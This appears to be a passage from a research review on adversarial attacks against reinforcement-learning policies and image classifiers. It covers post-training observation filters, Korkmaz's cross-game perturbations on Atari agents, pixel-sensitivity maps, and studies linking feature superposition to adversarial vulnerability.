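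Like networks that resist only FGSM, the specialist policies overfitted to a feature of their training attacks, so testing them accurately requires attacks that differ from those. The experiments covered only one robot, with three training runs per setting, and only attacks on observations.

### Defences added after training

A developer can filter a policy's observations instead of retraining it. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, tested such filters in 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence. The agents either landed a spacecraft in Lunar Lander, where they observed eight numbers, or drove in a motorway simulator, where they observed 25. They were trained with DQN, PPO or soft actor-critic (SAC), which also rewards varied actions.

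Each score below is the average return over perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.05, divided by the return without attack or defence, so a score of 1 means no loss. Smoothing averages the last three observations, squeezing rounds each value to 4 bits, and the detector replaces suspicious observations with the last one that looked clean.

| Agent and attack | No defence | Smoothing | Squeezing | Detector |
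|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, DQN, FGSM | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.55 | −2.02 |
| Lunar Lander, SAC, PGD | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.63 |
| Motorway, DQN, PGD | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Motorway, SAC, PGD | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

Several defences did far more harm than the attacks. Smoothing was consistently strong only in Lunar Lander, although Mohan and colleagues describe it as consistently strong without that limit. In the motorway task, it halved the score of an SAC agent that the attacks had not hurt. The agents had learned from unfiltered observations, so filtering itself makes their inputs differ from those they saw in training.

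Even the favourable scores may be too high, because the attacks in this benchmark use the policy's gradients but do not take the filter into account. A real attacker could do so. Rice and colleagues note that many filters for image classifiers looked effective until researchers designed attacks against them.

A high score can also be misleading. The motorway agent trained with PPO scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and every defence, possibly because it hardly uses its observations, which would make it robust without having learned much. In Lunar Lander, the PPO agent played poorly to begin with, and attacks raised its score to between 1.28 and 1.47.

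### Robust policies and natural changes

Resistance to attack has limited use if it makes a policy worse at handling ordinary changes. Korkmaz reports that robustly trained policies can do worse than normally trained ones when the image changes naturally, for example in brightness. This is plausible because adversarial training prepares a policy for small changes within a fixed limit. A change in brightness can alter every pixel by much more than that and still leave the scene easy for a person to recognise.

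It is hard to judge how general the finding is. The robustness of Schott and colleagues' specialist agents can fail to carry over even between two strengths of the same attack, which makes a failure under quite different changes less surprising. But their adaptively trained agent improved both with and without attacks, so robust training need not harm a policy under normal conditions. Neither they nor Mohan and colleagues tested natural changes.

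The motorway SAC agent also hints that a policy can be robust to adversarial attacks but not to natural changes. FGSM and PGD did not lower its score, but smoothing, which was not designed to harm it, cut the score by nearly half. However, the agent had no robust training, and smoothing may have changed its observations by more than the attacks were allowed to. A fair test of Korkmaz's finding would train ordinary and robust policies for the same games, apply the same natural changes to both, and vary the size of those changes from within the limit set for the attacks to well beyond it.

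## Studies of the features that networks learn

Attacks, altered games and robust training reveal brittle features only through the mistakes those features cause. Other studies look for the features themselves, either as input directions to which a network is unusually sensitive or as directions in its hidden-layer activity.

### One perturbation for many frames and games

Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, tested whether policies for different Atari games are sensitive to the same changes in the image. (The MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are the games.) The experiment has three steps:

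1. Take a random frame from one game and search for a small change that makes the trained policy choose a different action.
2. Keep the direction of this change and rescale it to a fixed Euclidean length.
3. Add exactly the same change to every frame of a new episode, in the same game or in a different one.

Korkmaz set the length of the fixed change so that Gaussian noise of the same size hardly affected the score. If the change does serious harm, its direction must therefore matter. All the policies were double DQNs, a refinement of DQN.

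The table gives the impact of each change, averaged over ten episodes. Impact is the drop in score divided by the drop from taking the worst action in every state, so 0 means no harm and 1 means total failure. Most columns show results for an elastic-net attack, which penalises the sum norm as well as the Euclidean norm and so tends to alter fewer pixels. The last column shows results for an attack by Carlini and Wagner that penalises only the Euclidean norm.

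| Game | Random noise | New change for every frame | One change, same game | One change, another game | One change, another game (Carlini and Wagner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Road Runner | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| James Bond | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Crazy Climber | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Time Pilot | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
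| Pong | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

With the elastic-net attack, a single change from another game had an impact above 0.8 in four of the six games. With the Carlini and Wagner attack, such a change did no more harm than noise in three of the six. Korkmaz concludes that the sensitive directions do not depend on the state, the game, the training algorithm or the architecture, but the results in the last column do not fully support this.

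In James Bond, making the same change to every frame did far more harm than making a new change to each one. The new changes caused a variety of wrong actions. The fixed change kept pushing the agent towards the same action, and part of its impact came from this repetition, which stopped the agent from jumping far enough to clear obstacles.

The repetition is also Korkmaz's main evidence that the directions correspond to features. In Crazy Climber, 71% of the actions that the change altered became the same action. In Road Runner, 28% became one of the two actions that move the player directly left, compared with the 11% expected from an even spread over all 18 actions. Korkmaz argues that such a direction is a non-robust feature that the policy uses to choose the repeated action.

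That is plausible, but a non-robust feature, as Ilyas and colleagues define it, must also help to predict the right answer on unaltered inputs, which these experiments do not measure. Nakkiran's perturbations also pushed images towards a chosen class, yet a new network learned nothing useful about the class from them.

Korkmaz's linear example suggests a simpler reason why one change can work on many frames. Suppose a policy gives action a the score wₐ·s in state s. Adding εw_b to the state raises the score of action b by ε‖w_b‖², whatever the frame shows. If the other weight vectors overlap little with w_b, a large enough ε makes the policy choose b in every frame. A random change of the same length is nearly perpendicular to every weight vector, so it has little effect. Near-linearity could therefore explain why a change works throughout one game. For the same change to work in another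 game, the two networks must also have similar weight vectors.

### Shared design as an alternative explanation

The networks could have similar weights because the games contain the same brittle features, or because the policies share a design. All of them were double DQNs trained on the same version of the Atari games, with images prepared in the same way. Networks with the same design might react similarly to certain pixel patterns in any game. Bubeck and colleagues showed that even untrained networks can respond steeply to changes in some directions.

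Korkmaz tested four variants of the double DQN, all in Pong. A change computed on one variant had an impact of 1.0 on all four, and a change from another game had an impact between 0.97 and 1.0. But the variants differ only in which stored steps the learner replays most often and in how the last part of the network calculates Q-values. Their image-processing layers are normally the same. Pong is also the least informative game for this test, because nearly every non-random change in the main experiment ruined the agent's play there.

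The noise control has another weakness, because Gaussian noise spreads over the whole image while an elastic-net change can concentrate on a few pixels. A few bright pixels, like the fake ball in Huang and colleagues' attack, might disturb any Atari policy that tracks small objects. Moving the same pixel changes to random positions would be a better control. Computing the change on an untrained network, or applying it to a policy with a quite different image-processing network, would also help to separate the explanations. Until someone runs such tests, the overlap is good evidence of shared sensitivity but weaker evidence of features that belong to the games.

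### Ordinary and adversarially trained policies

Korkmaz also applied changes computed on ordinary policies to adversarially trained ones. Changes from the same game had an impact of 0.40 in Road Runner, 0.76 in Bank Heist and 1.0 in Pong, compared with at most 0.06 for noise. Changes from another game had an impact of 0.55, 0.24 and 0.66 respectively. Adversarial training had therefore not removed the shared sensitivity. The comparison may be unfair to adversarial training, though, because this defence prepares a policy for changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, and a change with a fixed Euclidean length can exceed that on some pixels.

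In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) compared the smallest changes within the 1/255 limit that altered each policy's action. She used a Fourier transform to split each change into low frequencies, which are broad, gradual changes across the screen, and high frequencies, which are differences between neighbouring pixels. In Road Runner, Bank Heist and Freeway, the changes that worked against adversarially trained policies were concentrated at lower frequencies.

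Korkmaz suggests that adversarially trained policies may be more sensitive to low frequencies than ordinary policies are. The spectrum alone does not establish this, because adversarial training could have reduced sensitivity at all frequencies, but most at high ones. Comparing how large a low-frequency change each kind of policy can withstand would settle the question. The suggestion is consistent with her report that adversarially trained policies can perform worse under changes in brightness, which are low-frequency changes.

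To locate the sensitivity on the screen, she set one pixel at a time to zero and measured

K(i, j) = Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a′),

where a* is the policy's normal action and a′ is the one it prefers once pixel (i, j) is zero. Both values refer to the unaltered state, so K is the expected cost of the mistake. It is zero if the action stays the same.

In Road Runner, the ordinary policy was sensitive to several rows of a region that the player can never enter, while the adversarially trained policy was sensitive to a single column elsewhere. In Bank Heist, the two policies' sensitivity maps looked similar, and the ordinary policy's sensitive area included the fuel gauge. The player loses a life when the fuel runs out. In Freeway, the ordinary policy was sensitive where the agent moves, while the adversarially trained policy's map showed a regular grid. Korkmaz hypothesises that adversarial training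 separates a policy's weak points from the parts of the screen that matter for good play. The grid may instead come from the network's first layer, which applies its filters at regular intervals.

Korkmaz measured how concentrated each map was by dividing its ℓ1 norm by its Euclidean norm. The square of this ratio is the number of equally sensitive pixels, out of 84 × 84 = 7,056, that would give the same ratio if all the other pixels had zero sensitivity.

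| Game | Ordinary policy | Adversarially trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 2,887 | 419 |
| Bank Heist | 1,475 | 24 |
| Road Runner | 1,099 | 128 |
| Pong | 2,480 | 4 |

The remaining sensitivity of the adversarially trained policies is therefore much more concentrated. This does not make them more fragile overall, because a policy that reacts to only four pixels may be very hard to disturb. The method also misses some sensitivity to dark pixels, because setting them to zero hardly changes them.

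Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced single pixels with a direction that summarises many frames. For each frame i, she computed the gradient gᵢ of a loss that rises as the policy's preferred action becomes less probable. She then found the unit vector z that maximises the average of (z·gᵢ)², which is the first principal component of the uncentred gradients. In adversarially trained policies, this direction again concentrated on a few areas, but in different places than in ordinary policies. In Road Runner and Freeway, the length of the gradient also varied much more from frame to frame, so these policies were unusually sensitive at some moments.

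Korkmaz also computed the main sensitive direction from one run of an ordinary policy and measured how much of the squared gradient it captured in another run, as a percentage of what the best direction for that run captured. The figure was 99% in Freeway, 84% in Bank Heist and 77% in Road Runner, but only 49% in Pong. If the main sensitive direction in Pong differs this much between two runs of the same policy, it is odd that changes from other games work so well there. Perhaps many different directions can ruin a Pong policy, which would explain the earlier result without any single shared feature.

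### Three features in two dimensions

These studies describe policies' sensitivity to the input image, but not how the network stores what it has learned. The superposition account of this storage assumes that a hidden layer represents each feature as a direction, and that the layer's activity h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the amount of the feature present. If there are more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be perpendicular.

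Suppose that a layer with two dimensions stores three features along

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1), v₃ = (−0.71, 0.71).

The network computes a readout for each feature j, the dot product vⱼ·h, and outputs the feature with the highest readout. If only one feature is present, its readout is the highest, so the overlap causes no mistakes. In a second example, the input has 0.6 of feature 1 and 0.4 of feature 2, and an attacker adds 0.2 of feature 3.

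| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount before | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Readout before | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.14 |
| Amount after | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Readout after | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.06 |

Feature 1 is still the largest, but the network now outputs 2. The attacker's push along v₃ changed neither feature, but it lowered the readout of feature 1 by 0.14 and raised that of feature 2 by the same amount.

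Interference between features depends on how their directions are arranged as well as how many there are. If the three directions were 120 degrees apart, adding feature 3 would lower the other two readouts equally, and the largest feature would always have the highest readout. In a real layer, an attacker can push many overlapping features slightly, and the small effects on one readout add up. Goodfellow and colleagues made the same argument about small changes to many pixels, and here it applies to stored features.

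### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

Gorton and Lewis tested this account in toy networks that receive 100 features, compress them into 20 hidden units and try to reconstruct the originals:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. They controlled superposition through sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent from an input. When features seldom occur together, overlap does less harm and the network stores more of them. A stored feature has a weight vector of length about one, so the sum of the squared weights divided by 20 gives the number of features per dimension. Above 1, some features must overlap.

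In their first experiment, Gorton and Lewis varied superposition by training 30 networks on inputs in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. They attacked each network with one gradient step, limited to 10% of the average input's length, and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. With a different attack, calculated from the weights, the correlation was about 0.99. Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs, which complicates the comparison, but Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should make a network harder to attack, so this would hide the effect rather than create it.

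The second experiment varied robustness by training networks on an equal mix of ordinary and adversarial inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks. In one pair the researchers compared in detail, the robust network's features overlapped about half as much on average as the ordinary network's. The robust networks also resisted attacks better than expected from their number of features per dimension, which suggests that the arrangement of features matters here too.

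Nobody can set the amount of superposition in a full-sized classifier, so Gorton and Lewis could repeat only the second experiment. They used ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet with Euclidean attack budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, and estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activity from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. More superposition should make this harder. With the number of directions used at a time held fixed, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately.

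The researchers could think of no other explanation, but another is that a robust network may ignore many faint patterns, which could make its activity simpler to reconstruct whether or not the stored features overlap. It is also unclear why Gorton and Lewis describe stages with up to 2,048 dimensions, since a standard ResNet18 ends with 512.

They also counted the active dictionary directions in attacked images. In the last stage, PGD raised the average count from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work by activating many overlapping features. FGSM raised it only to 128, although FGSM also fools ordinary networks. In any case, Gleave and colleagues showed in experiments with random opponents that unusual internal activity is weak evidence about the cause of a failure.

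### Predicting an attack from the overlap

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used the overlap between features to predict what an attack will look like. Their toy network receives several pieces of evidence for each of k classes, compresses them into m dimensions and must name the class with the most total evidence. Because this rule is exact, they could check that an attack had not changed the correct answer.

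For a network without non-linear units, they proved that the best Euclidean perturbation for moving an input from class j to class k is proportional to

W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j),

where W_e is the matrix that compresses the input and w_j and w_k are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. The attack changes each input in proportion to its overlap with the difference between these directions. In the three-feature example, an attack from 1 to 2 changes the features in the ratio −1 to 1 to 1.41, so the unrelated third feature gets the largest push.

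PGD found almost exactly these perturbations, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). This result nearly follows from the network being linear. In a more informative test, the compressed layer was as wide as the number of classes, so the network could store them all at right angles. A thousand attacks then produced no adversarial examples at any perturbation size tested. Overlap therefore caused the adversarial examples in this task, which contained no wrong labels for the network to memorise.

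The same study suggests that attacks transfer between networks trained on similar data because the data largely determine which features overlap, giving the networks shared weaknesses. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, networks trained from different random weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the evidence for some pairs of classes tended to occur together, 33% transferred. When the pattern of correlations covered all the classes, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

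Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. Ilyas and colleagues' two-input classifier, for example, is vulnerable even though it has no hidden layer in which features could overlap.

They then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two other sets of photographs, with a narrow layer inserted before the final classification step. For each successful attack, they compared the perturbation's effect on each class's score, estimated from the gradients, with the effect predicted from the overlap between the class directions. They left out the original and target classes, which would match automatically. In one attack that changed the classification from truck to car, the perturbation also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted from the overlap.

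On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the lists was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, 0.59 with five and 0.16 with ten, one for each class. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. The 0.89 figure needs some caution because a move from one class towards another has few possible directions in two dimensions, so some agreement is likely whatever the cause. The two-dimensional layer also reduced ordinary accuracy to 58.7%, from 89.3% with ten dimensions.

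Networks without the extra layer can still compress their features into few dimensions. When the researchers increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions that CIFAR-10 networks effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Overlap between the class directions therefore predicted little about the attacks at the lightest penalty. Overlap in earlier layers might still matter there, but the main tests cover only the final layer. Those tests also measure the pattern of the attacks, not their success rate, so they do not show how much of a classifier's vulnerability superposition causes.

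### Why robust training might leave less to store

Gorton and Lewis did not explain why adversarial training should reduce superposition. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that the training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the same space.

Elimadi used the same toy network but chose in advance which features would be fragile, multiplying 30 of the 100 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. A small perturbation could easily erase the 70 weak features. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels of sparsity tested. At the two highest levels, a network with ordinary training kept all 100.

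The experiment's design makes this striking match likely. At a sparsity of 0.88, three or four strong features are usually present, each with a value of about 5.6, so a typical input has a length of about 10. The attack budget is a tenth of that length, or about 1, while no weak feature exceeds 0.2. An attacker can therefore erase or fake any weak feature, and the network loses almost nothing by ignoring them all. Elimadi acknowledges that the experiment only approximates Ilyas and colleagues' idea, because the network reconstructs its inputs rather than predicting labels. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but it does not show that the mechanism operates in image classifiers.

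The proposal connects two explanations that people often present as rivals. Ilyas and colleagues describe which patterns in the data are useful but fragile, while superposition is about how a network stores what it learns. A network that learns many faint but useful patterns has more features to store, so its features overlap more. The definitions are also compatible. Ilyas and colleagues count any function of the image as a feature, so a readout is a non-robust feature if it normally predicts the label but an attacker can reverse it through overlapping features.

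Researchers still disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Elimadi attributes fragility to a weak signal in the data. Stevinson and colleagues argue that it depends on how the network stores the feature. In their account, the same feature can be robust if it is stored at right angles to the directions that decide the network's answer, and fragile if it is not.

Elimadi's explanation also weakens one of Gorton and Lewis's arguments. If adversarial training works by removing fragile features, lower superposition may be a by-product of robustness and not its cause. Stevinson and colleagues' experiment with the wider layer is then better evidence that superposition causes vulnerability, because removing the overlap removed the adversarial examples.

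### Robust networks with more features

Adversarial training does not always reduce the number of features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated the number with sparse autoencoders. They calculated each dictionary direction's share pᵢ of the total activity and then the effective number of features,

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

If four directions have equal shares of the activity, the feature count F is 4. If one has 70% of the activity and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. In toy networks with known features, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true values.

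The researchers then trained networks against PGD on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. With two classes, adversarial training increased the number of features, by as much as a factor of two. With ten classes, it could reduce the number by up to 60%. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features, while those with 512 gained them even when there were ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost features and later ones gained many. Bereska and colleagues conclude that robust training adds features when a network has spare capacity and removes them otherwise.

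This contradicts the simple prediction that robustness requires less superposition, and Elimadi's mechanism cannot explain the gains. It may not contradict Gorton and Lewis's ResNet result, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and Bereska and colleagues' rule predicts a loss of features on such a demanding task. More features also do not always mean more overlap, because a layer that goes from half a feature per neuron to one still has room to store each feature separately.

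The measures are uncertain. Bereska and colleagues found that the feature count depends on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary and on how strongly training penalises activity, so they recommend comparing only networks measured with the same settings. Gorton and Lewis used reconstruction error instead, and the two measures could give different results for the same network. Neither measure captures how the features are arranged, which, judging by the toy models, may matter as much as their number.

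None of these four studies tested superposition in a game-playing policy. Stevinson and colleagues' prediction may not carry over to the final layer of an Atari network, which usually has hundreds of units to represent at most 18 actions. The actions need not overlap unless training confines them to few dimensions. Overlap is more likely in the layers that process the image. Researchers could look for it there by fitting sparse autoencoders to ordinary and adversarially trained policies for the same game. Applying Korkmaz's fixed perturbations to those policies would then show whether a perturbation that works across games activates the same kind of overlapping features in each policy.
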